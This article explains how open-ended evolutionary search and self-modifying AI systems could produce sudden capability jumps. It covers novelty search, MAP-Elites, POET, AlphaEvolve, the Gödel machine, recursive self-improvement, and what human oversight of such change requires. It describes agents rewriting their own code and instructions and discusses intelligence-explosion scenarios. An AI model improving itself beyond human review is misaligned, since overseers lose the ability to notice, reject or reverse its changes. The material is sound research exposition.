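# Open-Ended Search and Directed Self-Modification as Routes to Sudden Gains in AI Capability

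## What are the two routes, and what would count as a capability jump?

Open-ended search and directed self-modification are two ways for an AI system to improve with little or no human design work. In open-ended search, which borrows from biological evolution, a program generates many variants of a design, keeps the ones that are successful or merely different, and builds further variants on those, without converging on one fixed goal. In directed self-modification, a system uses a model of its own design to predict which changes will help, and makes them. Both ideas are decades old, and both interest safety researchers because either might produce a large gain in ability before anyone has prepared for it. How likely that is depends partly on what counts as a sudden gain, which people define in several ways.

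### Two small examples

Suppose a walking robot's controller is a list of forty numbers that set when each leg lifts and how far it swings. A program copies the list, changes a few numbers at random, runs the new controller in a simulator for ten seconds and measures how far the robot gets. If the robot gets further than before, the new list replaces the old one. This is blind variation, because the program has no estimate of which numbers matter. Over a hundred thousand rounds, it can still find a good gait. So far, the search has a single goal, distance. It becomes open-ended if the program keeps an archive of every controller that moves the robot in a new way, including crawling and hopping, and picks the parents of new variants from that archive.

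A coding agent can illustrate the other route. Such an agent is a language model that works in a loop, reading files, running commands and checking results until it finishes a task. In this example, the agent keeps failing at repairs in long files. It reads the logs of those failures, then its own source code, and finds that its editing tool rewrites the whole file each time and sometimes drops lines. It writes a tool that replaces only the lines in question, reruns the failed tasks, and keeps the new tool because more of them pass. Because the agent had diagnosed the problem first, it needed only one try, while the robot program needed thousands.

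The language model inside such an agent is a foundation model, a large pretrained model on which developers build other systems. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the word scaffold for everything around the model: prompts, memory, tools and control logic. The agent in the example changed only its scaffold. Such changes are typically faster and easier to reverse than changes to the model, but changes to the model spread a gain across many tasks.

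Both examples also need an evaluator, which decides which changes survive. The robot's evaluator is the distance in the simulator, and the agent's is the rerun of failed tasks. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, defines an evaluator as any mechanism that turns a candidate into a quality signal, such as a proof checker, a test suite or a human rater. It ranks evaluators from formal verifiers, the strongest, down to a system's assessment of its own work, and observes that self-improvement has gone furthest where the evaluator is strongest.

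### Where the contrast blurs

"Evolution versus self-understanding" combines three differences: where the proposed changes come from, what the evaluator keeps, and whether the improver itself changes. The table compares five methods on these properties. One of them, novelty search, rewards behaviour unlike anything seen before, whether or not it brings a goal closer.

| Method | Source of changes | What survives | Does the improver change? |
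|---|---|---|---|
| Random mutation | Blind | Higher scores on a fixed test | No |
| Novelty search | Blind | Behaviour unlike the archive | No |
| Language model proposing code edits | Informed by general knowledge of code | Higher scores, often with an archive | No |
| Self-rewriting agent | Informed by its own code and failures | Higher test scores; in some designs an archive | Yes, usually the scaffold |
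| AI laboratory automating its own research | Informed by theory and experiment | Whatever benchmarks and staff favour | Yes, including the foundation model |

A system can have some of these properties without the others. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a framework in 1987 in which, as Ren and colleagues describe it, evolution acts on the learning procedures as well as on the solutions they produce. The improver changes, but nothing has to understand it. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two systems in which a language model writes candidate programs, are nearly the reverse, because the proposals are informed but the model that makes them doesn't change. Even that "No" needs some qualification, since some of the algorithms such systems discover end up in the infrastructure for building AI, as Chen and colleagues point out. Self-rewriting agents also differ in what they keep. The Gödel machine, a theoretical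 design, accepts a rewrite only with a mathematical proof that it will help, while the Darwin Gödel Machine tests its rewrites and keeps an archive of them.

Recursive self-improvement, in which the improved system makes the next improvement, depends on the last column of the table. A laboratory that automates its research is partway there. By Anthropic's account, which Chen and colleagues relay, its model Claude was writing over 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026, while the choice of research directions remained a bottleneck. (Their own use of "open-ended" is narrower than the usual one in evolutionary computing. They reserve it for systems that also alter the criteria by which they judge improvement.)

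The source of the changes matters most when a search gets stuck. The fitness landscape, an idea from evolutionary biology, shows why. It is a map of every possible controller, where designs one small change apart are neighbours and the height of each point is its score. A search that accepts only improvements moves uphill and stops at the first local optimum, a design *x* whose score *f(x)* no neighbour beats, although some distant design *z* has *f(z)* > *f(x)*. A controller that makes a robot shuffle on its knees may be such an optimum. Walking would be faster, but it requires a dozen numbers in the controller to change together, and the robot falls over with every controller in between.

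Which designs count as neighbours depends on how the search generates changes. A language model can replace a whole subroutine in one edit, so it may reach in one step a design that random mutation would need many steps to reach. An archive can also help a search cross a valley, because it keeps poor performers, a few of which are stepping stones to better designs. Neither method is guaranteed to work, since the model tends to propose changes that already look likely to succeed, and most archived designs never lead to better ones. If a search does cross a valley, its performance may stay flat for a long time and then rise steeply, which looks like a jump from outside.

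### Measuring a jump

A usable definition comes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a survey of past technologies that the research group last updated substantially in 2020. It measures a discontinuity by how many years of progress, at the previous rate, arrive at once:

size in years = (new level − last level) ÷ previous yearly rate − years elapsed

Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new device now raises it to 800. At the old rate, that 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything above that large. It adds the label "robust" if a researcher judges that the new point lies clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

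This calculation depends on several choices. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* does not count progress that stalls for a century and then catches up all at once. A sudden rise in evolutionary search after a long plateau might therefore not count, because it may only bring the curve back to its old average. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* also excludes every case where a measure goes from zero to something, since that would be infinitely many years of progress and happens once for nearly everything. The choice of curve can matter more than the data. The steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes were growing linearly or exponentially, but 11 or 13 years ahead if they were growing hyperbolically, which fits the Royal Navy's ships better.

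The group examined 38 trends and found a discontinuity of at least ten years in 20 of them. Twelve trends had one that was both large and robust. Grace (2020), summarising the work, lists the ten events that caused these: the Pyramid of Djoser, the Great Eastern, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the Paris Gun of the First World War, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental missile and a ceramic superconductor of 1987. Such discontinuities occurred about once per trend per thousand years, yet accounted for some 14% of all progress. Because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to jump, these frequencies are a loose upper bound. The two AI trends in the set, chess ratings and image recognition, had no discontinuity of ten years or more, though the image data covered only a couple of years before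 the neural network AlexNet arrived in 2012.

The first nonstop transatlantic flight shows how gradual progress can produce a jump. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but until 1919 none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles across the ocean, so their speed had no effect on the record for crossing it. The first one with enough range crossed about four times faster than the best liner. How often jumps appear also depends on what is measured. Trends in particular product features, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for all other trends. By analogy, a leap on one narrow benchmark is weaker evidence of a capability jump than a leap on a broad one.

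Measuring a jump in years ahead of trend is awkward for AI, where trends are steep. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from the nonprofit evaluator METR, tracks the length of tasks that models complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take skilled humans. That length doubles about every 3.6 months. On that trend, a model one year ahead of schedule would handle tasks ten times longer than expected, which would already be very surprising. A model ten years ahead, the minimum for a "moderate" discontinuity, would have to handle tasks ten billion times longer. For AI it seems better to keep the formula, drop the ten-year threshold, and ask whether a new point falls well outside the scatter of the earlier ones.

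### Steps, bends and steep curves

A jump in capability is a step in the curve, which may afterwards continue at its old slope. A jump in the rate of progress is a bend after which the curve is steeper, even if no single point is remarkable. Growth that is fast but smooth has neither, because its curve was already steep. In the worked example, the step put the measure 190 units above its trend. If the yearly rate had instead risen sevenfold, from 2 units to 14, the same lead would have taken about sixteen years to build up, and it would have kept growing.

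OpenAI's recent figures show a roughly sevenfold increase in the rate of improvement. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, looked at how badly 13 of the company's base models predict unseen text, a measure that falls as models improve. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. This is a bend in the trend, but there are reasons to treat it with caution. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the measure leaves out everything models gain after pretraining, and reports a concern, which he doubts, that the bend is an artefact of measurement.

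Steps and bends can also occur together. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability. On three of the measures, the best-fitting curve gave reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, both a one-off gain and a trend two to three times faster than that of other models. Several smoothly accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so the shape of the change remains uncertain. The fourth measure showed no acceleration.

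In the historical survey, 15 of the 38 trends had a sharp change of rate, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace takes this as a hint that faster progress often follows a jump, but warns that it was a quick observation. Some of the overlap may come from the method, because AI Impacts recognises a new, faster trend only at its third point. Until then, it compares points after the change with the old rate and can count them as jumps.

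Many people picture an intelligence explosion as a feedback loop in which each improvement makes the next one easier. Such a loop would produce a steep curve. AI Impacts grants that it could feel much like a discontinuity, but each step would be only a little faster than the last. How sudden the growth looked would depend on how often anyone measured it. If a quantity doubled every week, yearly measurements would show a jump even though daily ones would show smooth growth.

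### What oversight requires

Oversight is people's ability to notice, understand, reject and reverse changes in time. To notice and understand a change, people need a record of it in a form they can follow. To reject it, they need the system to hold it back until someone has decided. To reverse it, they need a saved earlier version, though that is little use if the new version has already done something irreversible. Chen and colleagues sort systems by who validates each change: a person who reviews every one, a person who audits the results of an automatic signal, or nobody. Nearly all the work they surveyed falls into the second category.

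In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. He takes up a proposal from Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, under which laboratories would adopt common limits on measured capability and cross each one only once their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Tying the permitted pace to understanding is sensible because gains in capability do not by themselves improve understanding.

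The size of a jump is also separate from how surprising it is. The intercontinental missile cut the time to deliver a weapon between Moscow and New York from around 14 hours to around 24 minutes, one of the largest jumps in the survey. Yet Grace argues that an observer could have forecast it, because rocket speeds were climbing faster than aeroplane speeds and a rocket with enough range has to be very fast. By contrast, physicists were shocked in 1986 to find a ceramic that superconducted at around 30 kelvin, though this was not far above the trend. The temperature was about the limit that accepted theory allowed, and nobody had expected that kind of material to superconduct.

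A change is legible if a person can tell from it what it does, and this doesn't depend on how fast or surprising the change is. The robot's forty numbers may improve slowly and on schedule for a year without an engineer learning from them why the gait works. A person can read the coding agent's new editing tool in a minute, but reviewers won't keep up with an agent that writes thousands of such patches a day. Evidence can also be hard to interpret even with full access to it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports METR's estimate that AI might be speeding up AI progress at Anthropic by a factor of two. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The evaluators had seen that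 evidence in full, and they write that much of it still had more than one plausible interpretation.

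## How does open-ended search find things nobody aimed for?

An open-ended search keeps designs for reasons other than their score, to avoid getting stuck like the robot that shuffles on its knees. Researchers have tried several criteria for what to keep and compared most of them with ordinary goal-directed search.

### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, describe novelty search, in which new behaviour alone earns a candidate offspring.

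To run novelty search, an experimenter first has to decide how to describe behaviour in numbers. Lehman and Stanley's main test used a simulated robot in a maze, and they described each trial by the robot's final coordinates. Two robots that end up stuck in the same corner therefore count as behaving the same, however they got there.

The program then gives each new candidate *x* a novelty score, which is its average distance from the *k* candidates that behaved most like it:

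ρ(x) = [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)] ÷ k

Here μ₁ to μₖ are those nearest neighbours, and in the maze "dist" is the squared distance between final positions. If *k* is 3, a robot that finishes 1, 2 and 2 units from its nearest neighbours scores (1 + 4 + 4) ÷ 3 = 3, while one that finishes 10, 11 and 12 units away scores about 122.

The neighbours come from the current generation and from a permanent archive, which stores every candidate whose novelty exceeded a threshold when it appeared. Without a record of past candidates, a population could move back and forth between the same few corners and score well each time. The highest scorers become parents. The candidates in these experiments were small neural networks, and mutation could add neurons and connections, so simple behaviours tended to appear early. Once the search has exhausted those, only more complicated behaviours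 are new.

For comparison, Lehman and Stanley ran the same algorithm with the same settings but scored each robot by how close it finished to the goal. They also ran it with random scores. The table gives the number of runs that solved each maze.

| Maze | Novelty | Closeness to the goal | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
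| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | Not run |

On the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average and goal-directed search about 56,000. On the hard maze, novelty search took about 35,000 trials when it succeeded, while goal-directed search did no better than chance.

The hard maze has dead ends that run towards the goal, so a robot that enters one finishes near the goal and scores well. The real route leads away from the goal at first, so a robot that has learned only the beginning of it finishes further away, scores worse and leaves no offspring. Lehman and Stanley call such a problem deceptive, because selecting for higher scores leads the search away from the solution. Novelty search stops rewarding robots for reaching a dead end once a few have finished there, and a robot that sets off along the real route leaves offspring because hardly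 any others have finished where it does.

The effect was smaller in a simulated two-legged robot. A goal-directed search can favour whichever robot falls furthest forward, which is a poor start for learning to walk. Over 50 runs, gaits from novelty search covered an average of 4.04 metres in 15 seconds, compared with 2.88 metres for goal-directed search. The best gait covered 13.7 metres with novelty search and 6.8 metres with goal-directed search.

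### Too many ways to be new

The last row of the table shows the main objection to the method. With two outer walls gone, a robot could finish somewhere new every time by driving into empty space, without learning to steer round a wall. In *When Novelty Is Not Enough* (2011), Cuccu and Gomez tried a task with a much larger space of possible solutions and found that selecting for novelty alone had no advantage over selecting for the goal.

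The difficulty seems to depend on more than the size of the space. When Lehman and Stanley described each trial by 200 positions along the robot's path, or 400 numbers, novelty search still solved the enclosed maze without any significant loss of speed. A bigger factor is probably whether a robot needs a relevant skill to do something new, which it does inside the walls but not outside them.

The success of novelty search therefore depends a good deal on how the experimenter chooses to describe behaviour. *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search* points out that someone has to choose a description for each task, using prior knowledge of it. When Lehman and Stanley described behaviour only by distance from the goal, so that quite different places counted as the same, the success rate fell to 11 runs in 40. A person who describes robots by where they finish has already chosen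 a space that includes the goal, even though novelty search doesn't aim for it.

Quality-diversity methods are the usual reply to the objection. They collect many different kinds of design and also improve each kind. The best-known, MAP-Elites, comes from Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. Applied to robot bodies, it works like this:

1. Choose a measure of performance, such as speed, and a few features of interest, such as height and weight. Divide the range of each feature into intervals, which gives a grid of cells.
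2. Generate some random designs, measure them, and put each in the cell that matches its height and weight. If two designs belong in one cell, keep the faster.
3. Pick an occupied cell at random and make a mutated copy of its design.
4. Measure the copy. If its cell is empty, or holds a slower design, put the copy there.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the computing budget runs out.

The grid has a limited number of cells, so the search can't pursue trivial differences indefinitely. The search keeps a slow, heavy robot as long as it is the fastest of the heavy ones, and its descendants may be light and fast.

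Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on small neural networks that had to detect whether both halves of an eight-pixel image contained a target pattern. In 20 runs, it found better networks than a conventional evolutionary algorithm, even when compared only on the single best network, which was all the conventional algorithm selected for. Most good networks had parents in nearby cells. But the four lineages the researchers traced back to their beginnings passed through widely separated parts of the grid, so a search confined to one region might have missed the networks they led to. Mouret and Clune published these data as preliminary. MAP-Elites also relies on a person to choose the features, and it doesn't protect a stepping stone that differs only in a feature that person left out.

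### Evolving the training and the problems

Selection can also act on how a neural network learns. Before training a network, engineers choose settings such as the learning rate, which governs the size of each adjustment to the network's weights. Jaderberg and colleagues automated this choice in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017). Many networks train side by side with different settings. Periodically, a network that is doing badly replaces its weights and settings with those of a better one, then randomly alters the settings. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, relate this to Lamarckian evolution, in which offspring inherit what their parents learned as well as what their parents were born with.

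Population-based training takes no longer to tune a network than a single training run, but it is greedy. A lower learning rate tends to help at the next comparison and hurt later on. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) points out that good hand-tuned schedules often keep the rate high for much of the run, and that the automatic method ends up with worse networks. The method is related to open-ended search but lacks the archive that deals with deception by keeping candidates that improve slowly at first.

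So far, a person has set the problem, and it has stayed the same throughout the search. In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) let the problems evolve too. POET keeps a list of pairs, each consisting of an obstacle course and a neural network that controls a two-legged walker on it. The list begins with one flat course. At intervals, the program mutates courses whose walkers are doing well, for example by widening the gaps or raising the stumps. It admits a new course only if its walker initially scores between 50 and 300 points there, which excludes courses that are too hard or too easy, and it gives priority to the most novel candidates. Each walker trains on its own course. The program also tests walkers on one another's courses, and if one does better than a course's current walker, a copy of it takes over that course.

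Wang and colleagues then took three courses that POET had invented and solved, one with wide gaps, one with rough ground and one with high stumps, and trained new walkers on each from scratch with the same optimiser. They made five attempts per course, each lasting up to 16,000 training steps. The best scores were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, and a pass required 230. Because falling carried a 100-point penalty, the walkers had learned to move forward a little and then stop in front of the first serious obstacle. A curriculum that gradually increased the difficulty up to a chosen course also failed on challenges that POET had solved.

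The comparison favours POET in one respect, because the test courses were ones it had already invented and solved. POET can't be relied on to solve a particular course chosen in advance. The courses it invented also varied only in their stumps, gaps, stairs and roughness. A follow-up paper, *Enhanced POET* (2020), acknowledges that the original had difficulty balancing creativity with optimisation, and replaces the fixed list of obstacles with a small neural network that generates the terrain.

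### Language models as the source of variation

In *Evolution through Large Models*, Lehman, Gordon and colleagues (2022) replaced random mutation with a language model trained on programmers' recorded code edits. In one test, they put up to five bugs into a short program and compared the model's edits with random ones. A single edit had to fix every bug at once, so as bugs were added, random edits soon had almost no chance of working, while the model's success rate fell much more slowly. They then used the model to generate mutations in MAP-Elites. Starting from simple handwritten programs, the search produced hundreds of thousands of programs that built working two-dimensional robots, a kind of program that barely appeared in the model's training data.

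*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that applied the idea to open problems in mathematics. A person writes the skeleton of a program and an evaluator that scores its output, and leaves one key function for the search to improve. The system picks two earlier versions of that function from its archive, shows them to the language model in order of score, and has the model write the next version. If the result runs, it goes into the archive with its score. The archive is divided into separate "islands" so that one early success can't take over the whole archive. FunSearch found a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line; the largest previously known set had 496.

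Its successor AlphaEvolve edits whole programs, up to hundreds of lines long, and keeps an archive based partly on MAP-Elites. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report that the system found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices in 48 multiplications, one fewer than the record that had stood since 1969.

Novikov and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve on Google's own computing. One of its programs assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres and recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity. AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a forthcoming Google AI chip. Another of its programs sped up a core operation in the training of Gemini by 23%, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve itself runs on Gemini language models, so faster training helps to produce a better model for the next search.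 But this feedback is slow and weak. Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and say each cycle takes months, and even twelve successive savings of 1% would cut training time by only about 11%.

AlphaEvolve also gives some evidence that the archive and the language model both contribute to the results, at least on problems with a fast and exact evaluator. Its developers switched off parts of the system one at a time on two mathematical tasks. Results got worse when they gave the model the same starting program every time instead of building on earlier successes, and also when they used only a small language model.

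More recent systems apply the same method to algorithms that themselves learn. In *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, Yu, Gong and colleagues (2026) had coding agents rewrite entire optimisation programs, including the neural network that steers each one and the procedure for training it. The system stores every version in a tree and favours parents that score well and have few offspring, though any working version can be chosen. After 100 rounds, its programs beat the best human-designed ones on three kinds of optimisation problem. One of the agents also rewrites the agents' own instructions, so the system is partly self-modifying. Yu and colleagues note that Evolution through Large Models, by contrast, never changed its own mechanism for making improvements.

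### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that a group of about 10,000 AI agents had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The agents proved that a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed only by a smooth force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time while its total energy stays finite. The proof checker Lean has verified the proof, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called it the most important proof by an AI up to then, by a significant margin.

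OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the search. Staff started it on 1 September, after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved. They divided the agents into groups, asked some to prove that fluid motion always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down, and encouraged the groups to try different approaches. They also set easier problems, including the corresponding question for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents settled that question in about 50 hours, which surprised the staff. OpenAI then moved agents over from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler result to build on. Later, staff had OpenAI's coding agent Codex collect the most useful ideas from each group and passed them to the others. The proof came about 88 hours after the start, and checking it took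 another 17.

Lo and Zhao say the search resembles evolution and group it with FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, because it generated variants, kept the promising ones and passed on what was learned. It resembles POET even more closely, because the Euler proof was a stepping stone and a group stuck on one approach could receive ideas from another. But the search had a fixed goal, so it wasn't open-ended in that sense. People chose the target, picked the easier problems, noticed that the Euler result mattered and decided where the agents should go next. POET does all of this automatically.

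It is hard to tell how much the search itself contributed. OpenAI used a new model that it describes as a step change in performance, and switched to a further-trained version partway through. It reports no comparison with a single agent, or with 10,000 agents that shared nothing. Two mathematicians had also used OpenAI's products on related problems, and the company can't rule out that their de-identified data helped improve its models. It says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the mathematicians' unpublished work, and the proofs differ.

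Executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The agents wrote about 300 billion tokens, or fragments of text, across all the problems they attempted. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Willison (2026) prices these at $15 million, using the public rate for GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model. At that rate, the 130 billion tokens written for Navier–Stokes would cost about $6.5 million. If all 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, one agent would need about a century of continuous work to match their total time.

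### The case for general AI, and its price

Some researchers think open-ended search could produce general AI, meaning AI that can do most of what human minds can do. Jeff Clune, a co-author of MAP-Elites and POET, argued for this in *AI-GAs* (2019). On what he calls the manual path, researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one at a time and then have to work out how to fit perhaps hundreds of them together. Clune proposes instead an AI-generating algorithm that would search for the whole design. It would evolve the networks' architectures, their learning algorithms and, as POET does, the environments in which they learn.

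His argument rests partly on the history of machine learning, in which learned components have repeatedly replaced hand-designed ones once there was enough computing power. It also rests on evolution on Earth, which is an existence proof that an unplanned process can produce a mind.

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, go further, as their title indicates. They also offer a definition. A system is open-ended, relative to some observer, if the things it produces are both novel and learnable. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting product number *T* after studying the first *t* products:

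- The products are novel if prediction from a fixed amount of study keeps getting harder. For every *T* there is a later *T′* with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
- They are learnable if more study always helps. Whenever t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T).

Random static on a screen doesn't meet the definition, because watching it never makes the rest easier to predict. A textbook doesn't either, because a reader eventually runs out of new things to learn from it. The definition also addresses a puzzle Lehman and Stanley left open, which is why people soon lose interest in novelty search even though it can keep producing robots that finish in slightly different spots forever. On this account, people have learned the pattern and are no longer surprised.

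By the same standard, Hughes and colleagues argue, a language model trained on a fixed body of text isn't open-ended, because an observer with enough time could learn everything it has to offer. A superhuman system would have to keep making discoveries that are new to people and that people can still learn from. They think the ingredients for such a system are now available, including foundation models that can supply a sense of what humans would find interesting. Their argument supports the claim that superhuman AI would have to be open-ended. It gives weaker support to the claim that open-ended search is the way to build it, since a system could acquire the ability to make discoveries through ordinary training.

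The obvious difficulty with Clune's existence proof is how much computation evolution used. Ajeya Cotra's draft report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020) put the computation in animal nervous systems over evolutionary history at about 10⁴¹ operations. By Epoch AI's estimate, training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵, so evolution used some five thousand trillion times as much. Even that figure may understate the computation needed to repeat the process, because observers will always find that evolution produced intelligence on their own planet, however rarely it does so elsewhere, as Shulman and Bostrom point out in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012).

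Clune replies that nobody needs to copy evolution in such detail. Natural selection favored whatever helped organisms reproduce, which was usually something other than intelligence. An engineer can select directly for learning ability and let each candidate learn by methods far more efficient than mutation. Language models have strengthened this argument since 2019, because a search that starts from human knowledge can skip most of the failures. FunSearch needed millions of proposals from its language model, AlphaEvolve needed thousands, and Yu and colleagues' system ran for 100 rounds. These systems worked on different problems, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but all are tiny by evolutionary standards.

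The cost of a search also depends on how much it costs to test each candidate. A trial in the maze takes almost no computing, but fully testing a new learning algorithm for large models requires training a large model with it. If each test cost a million dollars, the roughly 35,000 trials that novelty search needed on the hard maze would cost $35 billion. Researchers reduce this cost by using cheaper proxies. Yu and colleagues trained each candidate for 5 passes during the search and only the winner for the full 20. This works if short tests rank designs in the same order as long ones, but in population-based training they can rank them differently.

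Adding more variants also brings diminishing gains in speed. In Lo and Zhao's mathematical model, an agent generates *n* variants of itself in each generation and keeps the best. In the most favourable case, the gain in its rate of adaptation grows roughly as 2 log *n*, so going from 100 variants to 10,000 only doubles it. On harder problems, the gain levels off no matter how many variants the agent generates.

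## How does a system that models its own design improve itself?

A system that could predict which changes to its own design would help could skip most of the costly tests that a search needs.

The best-known argument about such systems comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British mathematician I. J. Good. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". His argument leaves open how long each step would take and whether later steps would be harder.

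In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) credits the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularising the term recursive self-improvement. In a 2008 essay of that name, Yudkowsky contrasted it with evolution and human invention. Evolution produced more complex animals but kept working by mutation and selection. People have improved their tools and their science, but their brains have hardly changed. An AI that could rewrite its own source code would change the intelligence that does the inventing. Yudkowsky expected such a loop either to peter out quickly or to accelerate sharply.

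A program can work on itself without getting into such a loop. A compiler, which translates programs into machine code, can make itself faster by compiling its own source code. Compiling it again brings no further gain, because the new compiler does the same translation faster but is no better at finding improvements.

### What a self-model adds to learning

Most machine learning changes what a system does but not how it learns. Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program got better with experience, but its learning procedure stayed as he had written it, so Ren and colleagues class it as an advanced learning system rather than a self-improving one. Ordinary neural-network training likewise changes the network's weights but not the rule for adjusting them.

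A system that models its own design has a description of its workings that it can read, reason about and edit. Suppose an agent's records show that its search tool takes 60% of its running time and its spelling checker takes 1%. Before changing anything, the agent can work out that making the search tool twice as fast would save 30% of the total, while doing the same for the spelling checker would save half a percent.

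EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat built around 1980, was an early attempt. It stored its own rules of thumb as pieces of program code so that it could generate, alter and test them. Ren and colleagues relay Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1987 criticism that EURISKO's success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules by hand. The system had no reliable way of its own to determine which edits were good.

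### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) addresses that problem by requiring a proof before every rewrite. The name refers to the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how a formal system can contain statements about itself.

A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary program for dealing with its environment and a second program, the proof searcher, that runs alongside it. It also starts with a set of axioms, which describe:

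- how its hardware moves from one state to the next;
- the exact code in its memory at the start, including the proof searcher;
- how the environment responds to what it does, with probabilities where the response is uncertain;
- which events bring rewards and what its computations cost;
- the utility to maximise, usually the total reward it can expect over its remaining lifetime;
- the rules of arithmetic, probability and symbol manipulation needed to reason about the rest.

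The proof searcher derives theorems from these axioms. It is looking for a theorem of one particular form, about some candidate rewrite:

u(run the rewrite now) > u(keep the present code and go on searching)

Here *u* is expected utility. When the proof searcher finds such a proof, the machine runs the rewrite, which can replace any of its software, including the searcher.

The right-hand side makes the condition demanding. Suppose a machine has 1,000 steps left and earns 1 unit of reward per step. A rewrite would take 10 steps to install and then earn 2 units per step, but it would delete the proof searcher to free memory. Switching would earn 990 × 2 = 1,980 units, compared with 1,000 for never changing. But suppose the axioms imply that after 100 more steps the searcher would find a rewrite that earns 4 units per step and also takes 10 steps to install. Waiting for that rewrite would earn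 100 + 890 × 4 = 3,660 units, so the machine should reject the first one. If the first rewrite left the searcher in place, the machine could install it, search for 100 steps at the doubled rate and then install the second. That would earn 200 + 880 × 4 = 3,720 units, so the machine should accept the first rewrite.

Schmidhuber calls every rewrite the Gödel machine accepts "globally optimal" because the machine compares switching now with everything its searcher might otherwise go on to find, whereas a hill-climbing search compares a design only with its neighbours. The machine therefore can't accept a small gain that rules out a larger one it could have proved. This guarantee assumes that the axioms are consistent, and it is only as good as their description of the world. The new program may still not be the best possible one, because the machine can't accept a highly beneficial rewrite if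 no proof of the benefit exists. Gödel's results imply that any consistent system of this strength leaves some true statements unproved.

Nobody has built a practical Gödel machine, although Schmidhuber and Bas Steunebrink worked out parts of a possible implementation around 2011. One problem is that the search for a proof can take too long. Schmidhuber's initial searcher tries every possible proof-generating program and gives shorter ones a larger share of the time. If a 100-bit program gets 1/2¹⁰⁰ of the time and needs one second to produce the proof, the search may take around 4 × 10²² years.

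Better provers would help with that, and AI systems now find proofs that seemed out of reach in 2003, including the one for Navier–Stokes. But the Navier–Stokes problem was already a precise mathematical statement. To prove that a new editing tool will help a coding agent, someone would first need axioms for the projects it will work on, the people who will give it instructions and the behaviour of a language model with billions of weights, and no one knows how to write them. The proof must also cover whatever the searcher might find later, and the machine will rarely have that information as readily as it does in the example. A Gödel machine with weak axioms would be safe from bad rewrites, but it would probably never change its initial program.

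### Trusting a successor that reasons the same way

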